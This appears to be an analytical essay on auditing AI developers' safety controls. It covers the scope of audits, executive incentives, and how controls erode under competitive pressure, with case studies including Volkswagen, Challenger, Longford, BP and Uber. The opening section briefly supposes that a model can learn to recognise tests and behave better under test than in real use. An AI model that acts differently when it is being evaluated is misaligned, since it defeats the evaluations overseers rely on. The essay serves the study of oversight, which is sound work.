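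Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known case of a product that met its requirements only under test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as the car's speed, the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they did not show how much the cars emitted in normal driving.

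The comparison with AI is limited because people at Volkswagen chose to cheat, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone at the developer intending it. An auditor could therefore interview the whole safety team and find no intent to deceive.

The way the deception was discovered applies better to AI. In 2013, researchers led by West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where two Volkswagens emitted many times the legal limit. This was black-box testing, since the researchers had no access to the software, but it took place under real driving conditions. Casper and colleagues are right that deeper access supports stronger conclusions about a given system, but an auditor with modest access to a model in real use may learn something that an auditor with full access to a test copy would miss. For an AI developer, that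 could mean sampling real conversations and agent sessions, with protection for customers' privacy, and comparing the model's behavior in them with its test results.

### What would settle the dispute

Much of this dispute is about facts that auditors could collect. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each finding state its conditions explicitly and lapse when they no longer hold. For the release gate, the conditions might be a particular set of weights and specific lists of tools and suppliers. Auditors could then rerun the main tests after every change and count how often the original conclusion still held. If it nearly always did, a narrow audit with a careful scope statement would deserve more trust than its critics give it. If the conclusion often failed to hold, a yearly report would be out of date for most of the year.

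Whole-company audits need a different trial because their supposed advantage is noticing what management left out. Two teams could audit the same developer, one working from management's description and the other free to look anywhere. Each would list the places where serious harm might start, and a year later someone would compare both lists with the incidents that had occurred since. A team that listed outside test environments in early 2026 would have done very well. If the team with free access did no better than the other, its cost and the exposure of secrets would be hard to justify.

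The sceptics' claim is about readers, so a survey could test it. Researchers could give people a clean report on a released product and ask whether the report covers the models the company uses in-house.

Checking whether test results predict behaviour in use will be harder, because the worst behaviour may be very rare. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A comparison based on a few thousand real sessions would probably contain no such case, even if the model was as dangerous in use as in testing.

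## Whether an auditor can find evidence of management's incentives and intent

Even if an auditor chooses the scope well and tests the model that customers use, the release gate can still fail later if managers decide to launch without it. Defenders of narrow audits think an auditor should not try to predict that decision. People who want auditors to examine the whole company think an auditor can at least find out what is pushing managers towards it. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "motives" covers several things, only some of which leave written records.

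### Four kinds of evidence

If a chief executive has promised to delay any model that fails a safety test, an auditor could look for the following evidence of whether the executive is likely to keep that promise.

| Evidence | Where to look | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated commitments | Safety framework, board resolutions, public statements | What the executive promised, and how firmly | A promise costs little until a model fails |
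| Incentives | Bonus plans, launch targets, testing budgets, delivery dates in customer contracts | What the executive gains or loses from a delay | Two people can respond differently to the same bonus |
| Conduct under pressure | Waivers, overruled objections, tests that staff missed or cut short | What the executive did when a delay was costly | Such occasions may be rare, or nobody wrote them down |
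| Intent | Nowhere directly | Only an inference from the other three | The same conduct can fit several intentions |

How managers act under pressure is the best guide to whether a control will hold, and an auditor can report it without inferring their motives. Suppose the records contain twelve requests for a waiver, meaning written permission to skip a test. The chief executive refused the three that arrived in quiet months and granted the nine that arrived in the last week before a launch. An auditor can report those counts. There may be an innocent explanation, such as staff asking that late only when the remaining test is trivial, and the auditor can check this by reading the nine requests.

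If an executive overrules someone in conversation, there is no written record of it. The auditor would have to interview the safety lead and the testers separately, and state in the report that the evidence consists of their accounts.

### What a written promise reveals

Outsiders can study written commitments without the company's help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention, and a firm promise scored higher than a phrase like "may consider".

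Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores are unsurprising because the team deliberately chose a standard well above current practice. A company that copied the best provision among the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54%, so most of them could promise far more by adopting provisions that already exist. The team worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

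The findings most useful to an auditor are about who can set a commitment aside. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% for describing how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model, but seven scored 10% or less for giving anyone the job of challenging management. In OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders can also decide without it, and the board of directors can reverse their decisions. If the leaders launched a model without consulting the group, an auditor who used the framework as the audit criteria might have no breach to report.

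Comparing versions of a company's policy shows when a promise weakens. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped its promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. The documents do not show why. As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company can simplify its public policy while tightening its internal practice, or the reverse.

Written commitments are much weaker evidence of what managers care about. xAI scored 50% for the tone its leaders set, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". Nvidia got the highest mark for risk culture, 75%, for promises such as regular safety drills and making risk part of engineers' daily work, but nobody checked whether the drills took place. xAI had promised to share its test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually publish them.

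Even Anthropic, the company with the highest score, had asked for only a narrow audit. Its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026, committed it to an outside review about once a year but limited that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

### How financial auditors use incentives

Accountants pay more attention to incentives than the case for narrow audits might suggest. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes auditing rules as well as inspecting auditors' files. In the PCAOB's *AS 2401*, its standard on fraud, auditors have to work with three conditions that are generally present when someone commits fraud:

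- **Incentive or pressure** gives a person a reason, such as a bonus that depends on an ambitious profit target.
- **Opportunity** comes from a missing or weak control, or from the power to override a sound one.
- **Rationalisation** lets the person justify the act. A manager might think of a false figure as temporary, because next quarter's sales will make up for it.

The PCAOB adds that "even otherwise honest individuals" can commit fraud under enough pressure. An auditor can therefore treat a bonus as a warning sign without assuming that the person who earns it is dishonest. All three conditions could easily arise at an AI developer. The head of product might earn a bonus for launching by June, have the authority to sign off when the safety lead is away, and believe that a rival's model is more dangerous.

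American auditors also have to read executives' pay contracts. When the PCAOB proposed this in 2012, it cited research on fraudulent reporting cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. Top executives were involved in 90% of them, according to Treasury & Risk's *Audit Eye on Exec Pay* (2012). The magazine expected auditors to look for pay that encouraged excessive risk-taking, but the final rule has a narrower purpose. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2110*, auditors read the contracts to identify how the accounts might be wrong, not to judge whether the pay is wise. They should also consider asking the head of the board's pay committee how the company designed its executives' pay.

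Auditors must include management override among the fraud risks at every company, however honest the managers seem. The PCAOB reasons that fraud often involves overriding controls that "otherwise may appear to be operating effectively", so a good result from testing the controls does not remove the risk. Auditors therefore perform three further tests, each of which has a fairly close equivalent at an AI developer.

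| Test for override in the accounts | Possible equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Examine entries in the ledger, especially those from the end of the period | Examine changes to the release gate's settings in the days before a launch |
| Compare last year's estimates with what happened, to see whether the errors lean one way | Compare last year's forecasts of what models could do with later test results |
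| Ask what business purpose an unusual transaction served | Ask why the company called a large launch a "preview", if previews do not go through the gate |

Auditors also assess the control environment, the conditions in which people carry out controls. The term comes from COSO, a committee of American accounting and finance associations whose framework most listed companies in the United States use to judge their controls. The control environment covers the integrity of senior managers, the board's oversight, lines of authority, the competence of staff, and how the company holds people to account, including whether targets put staff under excessive pressure. The PCAOB requires auditors to assess whether management's "philosophy and operating style" promote effective control, which takes broader judgement than counting approvals, the kind of test auditors prefer.

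Auditors use evidence of management's incentives and attitudes to decide where to look, and they don't certify that management is honest. If a sales director's bonus depends on annual revenue, for example, the auditor tests more of the sales from the last week of December. If those sales turn out to be real, the auditor can give a clean opinion without mentioning the bonus. Under AS 2110, a risk factor does not necessarily mean that there is fraud, and an auditor can't base an opinion on the assessment of risks alone. AS 2401 states that auditors may be unable to observe people's attitudes, and that an audit is "not designed to determine intent".

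An auditor of AI controls could work the same way. If the auditor learns that the head of product will get a bonus for a June launch, they could check every test and waiver from May instead of a sample. Defenders of narrow audits should not object, because every statement in the final opinion would still rest on evidence that someone else could check. But extra reading of May's test reports may lead only to an argument about whether the testers tried hard enough, whereas extra testing of December's sales leads to a figure that is right or wrong.

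The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose rules most auditors outside the United States follow, has just gone a little further. Its *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. Auditors will have to understand the company's culture and, if it has a whistleblower programme, how managers deal with allegations that staff make through it. Many audit reports, mainly those on listed companies, already describe the most important matters in the audit. When one of these concerns fraud, the auditor will have to say so in a subheading. Readers may therefore learn where the auditor saw the greatest risk of fraud, but still not what the auditor thought of the managers.

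### When honest staff neglect what nobody measures

Pay can also weaken a control without any fraud or override. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why, using a model of an employee with several tasks, some of which are easier for the employer to measure than others.

In a simple version of their model, the employee spends t₁ hours on a task that the employer can measure and t₂ hours on one that it can't. The employer pays a fixed wage β plus a bonus α for each hour of measured work. Leaving out the model's allowance for risk, the employee's gain is

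αt₁ + β − C(t₁ + t₂),

where C is the personal cost of the effort and depends only on the total hours. Moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one raises the employee's pay by α and costs nothing extra. With any positive bonus, the employee does best by moving all the hours. With no bonus, the employee has no reason to prefer either task, and the model assumes that people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. The employer can then simply ask for both.

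A fixed wage can therefore be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of one task and the employee would respond strongly to a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of such pay feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and writing. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

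The same calculation applies to a team preparing to release a model. Suppose the team has 100 hours and needs 20 for the records an auditor will check. It can spend the other 80 on shipping work, such as fixing faults customers would notice, or on deeper testing for dangerous behaviour. Each hour of shipping work earns the team 1 unit. A serious incident carries a penalty of 200 units, and each hour of deeper testing cuts the chance of an incident by 0.1 percentage points. An hour of testing is therefore worth 0.001 × 200, or 0.2 units.

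The team gets five times as many units for shipping work as for testing, so it spends all 80 hours on shipping and gets 80 units instead of the 16 it would have got for testing. The records are complete and the team passes the audit. Deeper testing would be worthwhile only if the penalty exceeded 1,000 units, because 0.001 × 1,000 is 1.

Nobody on this team has broken a rule or wished anyone harm, and an auditor would learn very little by interviewing them about their intentions. The auditor would learn much more from the bonus plan and a list of how the team spent its hours. Adding deeper testing to the audit would help only if the auditor could measure the quality of the tests. If the auditor just counted hours, the team could fill them with easy tests.

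Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can also encourage a task without a larger penalty, by cutting the reward for whatever competes with it. In this example, an hour of shipping work would have to earn less than 0.2 units. They also suggest putting easily measured work and hard-to-measure work into separate jobs. A developer could give the deeper testing to people on fixed salaries who gain nothing from the launch. An auditor could see from contracts and organisation charts whether a developer had done either of these things.

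The example is crude because many engineers would test a dangerous model without a bonus, out of conscience or professional pride. The value of testing to the team also depends on how much they think it reduces the chance of an incident. If they thought each of the first ten hours would cut that chance by 0.6 percentage points, those hours would be worth 1.2 units each, and the team would do them before working on shipping. Evidence about pay therefore shows an auditor what managers are encouraging staff to do, but not how much staff will change their behavior in response.

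### Assessing culture directly

Pay plans also don't show how fear and habit affect behavior. If the last person to delay a launch lost her job, her colleagues may keep quiet whatever the bonus plan rewards. Brundage and colleagues include safety culture in the audits they propose. They would examine it in depth periodically rather than monitor it continuously, because it changes more slowly than software.

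Some financial supervisors already try to assess culture. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dutch central bank hired organisational psychologists to examine how boards behave at the banks and insurers it supervises. They read internal documents, survey and interview staff, and sit in on board meetings. They look at how directors reach decisions and whether anyone challenges a dominant chief executive. The central bank then tells the board what they found and presses it to change.

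An examiner in the room can notice that directors fall silent whenever the chief executive speaks, which the minutes would never record. It is harder to establish how accurate the examiners' conclusions are. There is little public evidence on whether the banks that worried the Dutch examiners later had more trouble than others. The central bank makes such evidence hard to collect because its work can change what happens. If a board gets a bad report, changes its ways and avoids trouble, the examiners may have been wrong or their advice may have worked.

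In 2010, Jeremy Beus and colleagues pooled earlier findings on workplace safety climate, meaning employees' shared view of how much their employer values safety. They found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. Staff surveys may therefore partly reflect past accidents, and an AI developer might score well only because it had never had a serious one.

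A hired auditor would lack a central bank's legal powers and would need the company's permission to attend a board meeting, where directors might behave better than usual because they were being observed. It seems wiser for auditors to report specific facts than to grade the company's culture. They could report how many employees raised a safety concern last year, how long managers took to respond, and whether those employees later lost pay or responsibility. Even these facts need careful interpretation, since a year without any reported concerns could mean that nothing was wrong or that nobody dared to speak.

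### Judging a stated intention

Auditors do not certify motives, but they sometimes have to decide whether to believe what a company says it will do. For example, a company that intends to keep a bond until it matures can generally leave changes in the bond's market price out of its accounts. Because the auditor can't observe that intent directly, under the PCAOB's *AS 2501* they consider the company's record of doing what it said it would do, its written plans and budgets, its stated reasons, and its ability to carry out the plan.

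These questions suit a promise to delay dangerous models fairly well. Has the company delayed a launch before when a model failed a test? Does the schedule leave time to repair a model and test it again? Does the reason managers give for the promise match what they tell their staff?

The question about ability may be the most valuable, because people who argue about sincerity tend to forget it. A developer might have a contract to deliver a model to a large customer by 1 June, or need the revenue to repay a loan in July. Its managers could sincerely intend to delay a dangerous model and still find in late May that they can't afford to. The auditor can establish this from the contract and the loan agreement, without judging the managers' sincerity.

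The comparison with bonds is weak because a developer may go for years without a model that fails badly enough to test its promise. Until then, the auditor has only the documents and the developer's behaviour in milder cases. A company that sells its bonds early, by contrast, shows its auditor that it did not keep to its plan, and the auditor can treat its next statement with more suspicion.

### Checking the evidence against later conduct

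The argument over incentives would be easier to resolve if someone tested whether evidence of managers' incentives predicts what they do. Researchers have run similar tests in financial reporting. In 2006, Natasha Burns and Simi Kedia found that companies were more likely to misreport their results if the value of the chief executive's share options was more sensitive to the share price. In the same year, Merle Erickson, Michelle Hanlon and Edward Maydew found no consistent link between executives' share-based incentives and accounting fraud. If researchers comparing many companies get mixed results, an auditor should not expect to predict much from one developer's bonus plan alone.

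A trial for AI could use old records, so that no auditor would have to withhold a warning to see whether it came true. For example, a developer might have had 100 controls in place in 2025, ten of which managers set aside in 2026. One audit team would get the 2025 test results for the controls. Another would also get the pay plans, launch targets, budgets and waivers from that year. Neither team would know what happened in 2026, and each would name the 20 controls it thought managers were most likely to set aside.

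A team choosing at random would name two of the ten on average, and five or more only about once in 40 attempts. If the team with the extra records named six and the other team named two, and the result was repeated, defenders of narrow audits would have to accept that evidence about incentives adds something. Managers might have set aside all ten controls for the same rushed launch, so the trial would need to cover several launches, preferably at several companies.

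It would also need a second team working separately with the same extra records. If the two teams' lists were very different, the defenders would be right that such judgements depend too much on the auditor to belong in an opinion, even if one team happened to do well.

Sceptics would expect any success to fade once managers learned what auditors were looking for. A company could remove the launch date from the bonus plan but tell staff informally that it still counts. Researchers could test this by repeating the trial a few years after auditors started asking for pay plans, and interviewing staff about unrecorded overrides.

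## How pressure for speed and savings weakens controls that still pass

A control erodes when it gradually loses its protective effect while its outward form remains. Managers can keep the rule, the form and the signature but let the work behind them shrink. When managers override a control, or set it aside, they often leave a late signature or a missing test for an auditor to find, but erosion may not break any rule.

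### Why safe work drifts

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) describes work as happening inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond one the organisation goes broke, beyond another the staff have more work than they will put up with, and beyond the third the work stops being safe. Inside the space people have a lot of freedom, because no rule book covers every detail of a job. They keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of molecules in a gas.

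Managers push for lower costs, and staff look for ways to do the job with less effort. Both pressures move the work away from the boundaries of bankruptcy and overload, and so towards the boundary of safety. Managers see overspending in the monthly accounts, and staff notice overwork the same day. The safety boundary is much harder to see, and people may discover it only by crossing it.

Rasmussen thought that extra layers of protection hide this problem, because when someone breaches one of several defences, nothing visible happens. He concluded that where cost pressure dominates, "the defences are likely to degenerate systematically through time".

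Several layers of checks can weaken a great deal before any failure reveals it. Suppose a developer has three independent checks, and each misses a dangerous model one time in 100. All three will miss it one time in a million. If pressure weakens each check until it misses one time in ten, all three will miss one time in 1,000, which is a thousand times as often. Yet the developer could put 80 dangerous models through the weakened checks and still have a 92% chance (0.999⁸⁰) of catching every one. Its managers would reasonably think that the savings had done no harm. In practice the checks would not be independent, since one launch date can put pressure on all three at once.

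Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. His diagram of the accident includes decisions about the ship's design, the berths, the cargo, the number of passengers and the timetable. People in different departments made these decisions at different times, each trying to save money or time in their own work, and none could see how the others' decisions had affected the ship's margin of safety.

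The model may explain too much, because it gives no rate of drift and someone could describe almost any accident afterwards as the end of a long migration towards the boundary. Rasmussen also allows for pressure in the other direction. Safety campaigns can hold work back from the boundary, but only while they continue. The model therefore predicts that a control will weaken unless someone keeps pushing back, and an audit might be one way to do that.

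### How a warning becomes normal

Rasmussen's account applies even when nobody sees a warning. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a case in which engineers saw many. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and hot gas had damaged some O-rings on earlier flights.

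Vaughan found that NASA followed the same steps each time engineers noticed damage. They officially recorded it as a possible danger, reviewed the evidence, and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. At the next review they compared new damage with what they had accepted last time, not with the original standard. The limit therefore moved a little with each flight, and NASA did not notice how far it had moved in total. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that NASA's repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

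The people in Vaughan's account mostly followed procedure. They held the reviews and signed the forms, so an auditor who checked whether NASA had reviewed the O-rings before each flight would have found that it had.

The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches because of the O-rings, and that a project manager had waived it for six flights in a row before the last one. The senior officials who approved the final launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. They would have learned of both from a report that counted the waivers, even if it did not judge whether each one was reasonable.

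### Six releases through the same gate

The release gate could weaken in this way. In one of its named tests, skilled testers try to get the model to help with a biological weapon, but the policy does not say how long they should try.

Suppose five testers spend six weeks on the first release and find nothing. The product team asks whether the last week was necessary. It seems not to have been, so the next release gets five weeks. Later a rival announces a launch date, two testers move to another project, and someone points out that the new model is only a small update. Each cut has a reason, and none takes more than a week off the previous schedule.

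Suppose each model has a serious flaw that takes a tester 200 hours to find on average. If the testers search independently, the chance that they find it in h hours of combined work is 1 − e^(−h/200). With a 40-hour week, the chances for the six releases are as follows.

| Release | Weeks of testing | Testers | Tester-hours | Chance of finding the flaw | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
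| 1 | 6 | 5 | 1,200 | 99.8% | Finished and signed |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 1,000 | 99.3% | Finished and signed |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 640 | 95.9% | Finished and signed |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 480 | 90.9% | Finished and signed |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 240 | 69.9% | Finished and signed |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 80 | 33.0% | Finished and signed |

The numbers are invented, though press reports have described AI developers shortening their tests under competition.

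Cutting the hours from 1,200 to 640 lowers the chance of finding the flaw by only four percentage points. Managers who watched these early cuts closely would have correctly concluded that they did little harm. As the cuts continue, the chance falls from 91% to 33% over the next two releases.

Shorter testing also makes the results look better. Testers with less time find fewer flaws, so fewer models fail and fewer launches are delayed. A board that sees fewer failures with each release may think the models are getting safer.

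The auditor samples the test reports and signatures, and they are all in order. The hours are probably in the company's records too, so nobody has hidden anything. The criteria simply give the auditor no reason to call one week of testing an exception. Several additions to the policy would have changed that:

- **A minimum test time** of four weeks would have made releases 4, 5 and 6 exceptions.
- **A minimum depth** of 600 tester-hours would have caught the same three, and would also catch a company that kept the four weeks but gave the testers other work to do in them.
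- **A staffing rule** of at least four qualified testers would have caught releases 5 and 6.
- **A limit on waivers** of one a year would have caught release 5, if the company had waived the four-week minimum for release 4 and then again. Without a minimum there is nothing to waive, and the count stays at zero throughout.

All of these fit within a narrow audit, because someone else could check the dates, hours and names. Defenders of narrow audits can fairly say that the auditor should have reported the flaw in the gate's design, although the design may have looked sound when the auditor first read it, with five testers working for six weeks. An auditor who approves the design in the first year and afterwards checks only operation would miss the change. The auditor would see it clearly by comparing each release with the first one instead of the previous one.

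Hours are still only a proxy for thorough work, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that testers under pressure would fill them with easy prompts. Planting known flaws in a test copy of the model and counting how many the testers find would measure thoroughness more directly. Based on the figures above, they would find nearly every planted flaw at release 1 and about one in three at release 6. Rasmussen preferred a similar remedy, making the boundary of safe work visible to the people near it. He expected wider safety margins alone to disappear as people adapted to them.

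### A favourable audit at Longford

In September 1998, an explosion at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, owned by the Exxon subsidiary Esso, killed two workers and injured eight. The state of Victoria lost its gas supply for about two weeks. A flow of warm oil had stopped, and a heat exchanger became so cold that its steel turned brittle. When operators restarted the flow, the exchanger broke and released the gas that exploded.

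About six months earlier, an Exxon team had assessed Esso's safety management system and concluded that Esso had applied it successfully, with managers highly involved. *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion* (Hopkins, 2003) names two things the team missed.

One was a hazard study, a detailed look at how a plant could go wrong. Exxon's policy favoured doing one for each existing plant, and Esso had done so for the other two gas plants on the site. It planned a study of the oldest plant for 1995 and budgeted for it every year until 1998, but never carried it out. Hopkins thinks the study would have revealed the danger of losing the warm oil. Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon* (1999) reports that the company's internal inquiry found only that such a study might have identified the hazard.

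The other was a gap in reporting. Esso's system recorded incidents that hurt workers or could have hurt them, such as falls, but not upsets in the gas process. The assessors examined the system but missed this. In August 1998, after they had left, the plant lost its warm oil and ice formed on pipes that were normally too hot to touch. The incident went unreported and so was never investigated.

The controls around these gaps had been weakening for years. Esso moved its engineers from the site to Melbourne in 1992. Operators got used to running the plant with alarms sounding and took less notice of them, much as Vaughan described at NASA. Esso prioritized repairs by whether a fault might cause a fall or a similar injury, so a valve that mattered for the safety of the whole plant stayed broken for two weeks. The accident began with a mistake made while working around that valve by hand.

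It is less certain that a drive for savings caused all this. Hopkins blames cost-cutting for the departure of the engineers, the maintenance backlog and the missing study. But the Royal Commission that investigated the accident found that nobody had given a satisfactory reason for abandoning the study, and that Esso's maintenance staffing did not contribute to the explosion. The auditor, Exxon, was also Esso's parent company. Some plants are well run, so Hopkins goes too far when he writes that "any audit which conveys only good news is a bad audit". But at Longford, the auditors could have found the missing study by comparing a list of plants with a list of studies.

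### What BP's audits measured

The explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel, chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, to review safety at its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) and its staff interviewed more than 700 people and hired technical consultants to compare what the refineries did with what their documents said.

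The panel found that BP's safety audits mainly checked legal compliance and whether the required management systems were in place. BP did not seem to use the audits to find out whether those systems produced the safety it wanted, or how a refinery compared with the best in the industry. The panel also criticised the auditors' qualifications, the audits' scope and BP's reliance on its own staff to carry them out.

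Like Esso, BP judged the safety of its refining processes mostly by injury rates, which had improved a great deal. But many injuries come from falls and vehicle accidents, and a company can prevent those while its pressure valves and alarms deteriorate. The panel thought the improvement had given BP false confidence.

Still, BP's internal audits and investigations had already identified many of the problems behind the Texas City explosion, according to the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated it (Dittrick, 2007, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*). The panel found the same faults in audit after audit, especially overdue inspections of equipment. The auditors had written the problems down, but managers had not made sure that anyone fixed them. An auditor could catch this by counting the findings from the last report that are still open.

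In testimony to Congress, the board's chair, Merritt (2007), cited a 2003 BP health and safety audit that found a "checkbook mentality" at the Texas City refinery, where managers spent the money on hand instead of setting budgets large enough for the risks they had identified. She also said that BP's chief executive had ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending across the company soon after it bought the refinery's owner, Amoco. The finding supports the case for having auditors look at incentives, because an ordinary auditor noticed the pressure two years before the explosion and could report it as a fact about budgets.

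Whether the savings caused the disaster remains in dispute. EHS Today's *CSB* reports that BP rejected the board's view that budget cuts had harmed safety, and pointed out that its own investigation had not identified them as a root cause. The Baker panel did not have enough information to say whether BP had deliberately withheld money from safety, and its terms of reference excluded looking for the cause of the explosion.

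### Uber's test car

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. The operator behind the wheel, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at her phone.

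The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems could interfere. Uber's software also held back from hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency, to avoid stopping for false alarms. Both choices relied more on the operator to prevent a crash. Some months before the crash, Uber also went from two operators in each car to one. The second operator had mainly logged what the system did, but might also have noticed a colleague on her phone.

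This is an example of Rasmussen's problem of layered defences. An engineer could justify switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, and a manager could justify removing the second operator, because one operator was still in the car. Someone needed to review all the changes together, but the NTSB found that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety management system.

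There was no favourable audit in this case because there was hardly any oversight to produce one. Arizona did not review companies' safety plans before they tested on its roads. The federal government invited developers to publish safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. The company's cameras filmed the operators, and managers could have reviewed the footage to see whether operators were watching the road, but the NTSB found that managers rarely did. An auditor who checked only that every car had a trained operator and a working camera would have passed the programme and missed this weakness, which they could have found quickly by asking how many hours of footage managers had reviewed.

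The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause of the crash and that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to it. It did not show that Uber had made these changes to save money, so the crash is better evidence of how defences weaken together than of why they do.

### What three disasters can't show

All three cases are included here because people died. They show that audits and other checks can miss the erosion of controls, but not how often this happens. Nobody holds a public inquiry into a plant where the audit was right and no accident followed, so there could have been a thousand good audits for each of these failures, or only ten.

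Hindsight adds to the problem. Rasmussen pointed out that workers never follow rules to the letter, so after any accident an investigator can easily find someone who broke one. Signs of erosion must be easy to find too, since an investigator who spent a year at a refinery with a perfect record would probably find postponed studies, old alarms and a reduced staff.

The Baker panel examined five refineries, including the one that had exploded, and found serious weaknesses in safety culture at all of them, such as tolerance of serious departures from safe practice. The other four may have been lucky. Such weaknesses may also be common and only occasionally lead to disaster, in which case an auditor who reported them would be right, but an explosion would seldom follow.

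### The California inspections

An experiment avoids the problem of choosing cases by their outcomes. California's workplace safety agency randomly selects some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. In a 2012 paper in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 workplaces inspected this way with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected. Because the agency chose at random, a later difference between the groups is good evidence of the inspections' effects.

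The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries than the others, and their injury costs were 26% lower. The researchers took both figures from insurance claims, not from the inspectors' reports. They found no sign that inspected firms lost sales or jobs, or were more likely to close.

These firms prevented some injuries, which takes more than tidying records for an inspector. That seriously challenges the view that outside checks only produce paperwork. The result also goes against a pessimistic reading of Rasmussen, in which people adapt to every improvement until its benefit is gone.

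The experiment's findings apply only in part to AI audits. The inspectors were state employees who could fine an employer, arrived without warning, and examined machines and ladders as well as documents. An auditor hired and invited by a developer has none of these advantages unless a contract or law provides them. The experiment cannot show which advantage mattered most.

The kind of harm matters even more. Rasmussen argued that a company can measure its safety from frequent small accidents by counting injuries, but that disasters are so rare that it has to monitor each defence instead. The California study covers frequent accidents. If each site had a disaster once every 1,000 years of operation on average, 409 sites would have about two in five years, far too few to show whether inspections made a difference. BP and Esso had both reduced injuries before their explosions, so fewer injuries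 do not imply fewer disasters. The worst accidents at an AI developer would almost certainly be rare too.

### Testing stricter criteria and surprise visits

Because disasters are rare, researchers could plant as many flaws as they need and count how many the controls catch. Suppose several AI developers agreed to a trial covering 40 of their controls. Researchers would randomly assign the controls to four groups of ten. One group would have ordinary annual audits, one the stricter criteria on time, depth, staffing and waivers, one surprise visits, and one both the stricter criteria and surprise visits. For two years, outsiders would plant flaws at unpredictable times and record how many the controls caught.

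If controls with ordinary audits fell from catching 80% of the flaws to 50%, and those with stricter criteria stayed near 80%, the defenders of narrow audits could answer that erosion is a fault in the criteria, which auditors can fix without judging anyone's motives. If the controls with stricter criteria also fell to 50% while their records stayed perfect, the pressure Rasmussen describes would have shifted to whatever the criteria left out, and the sceptics would have the much stronger case. The group with surprise visits alone would show whether those visits can make up for loose criteria.

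In the trial, staff who know that outsiders are planting flaws may search harder than usual in all four groups, which would hide some of the erosion. The planted flaws would have to include new types, or testers would learn to look for the old ones. The 40 controls should also come from many companies, since one deadline can affect all the controls at a single company.

A surprise visit in a quiet month is a weak test, because controls erode when time is short. The auditor should be free to arrive unannounced in the week before a launch, when the company will least want a visitor, and the company should have to agree in advance to allow such visits.

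Developers could do a simpler version with records they already have, by adding up the tester-hours behind each of their last ten releases and marking the ones that came out within a month of a rival's launch. If those releases got as many hours as the rest, and hours per release had not fallen over time, that would be fairly good evidence that pressure had not weakened the gate. A steady fall would be worth reporting to the board even if every form was signed.

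## What has happened to safety controls at AI developers under competition

Since 2025, several AI developers have cut back or rewritten safety controls while competing to release models, and two have held a model back. In most of these cases, the company changed a rule it had written itself. An auditor who uses the company's framework as the audit criteria then has to judge the company by the new rule.

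### Shorter tests at OpenAI

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Their accounts are good evidence that testers had less time, but weaker evidence about what they missed.

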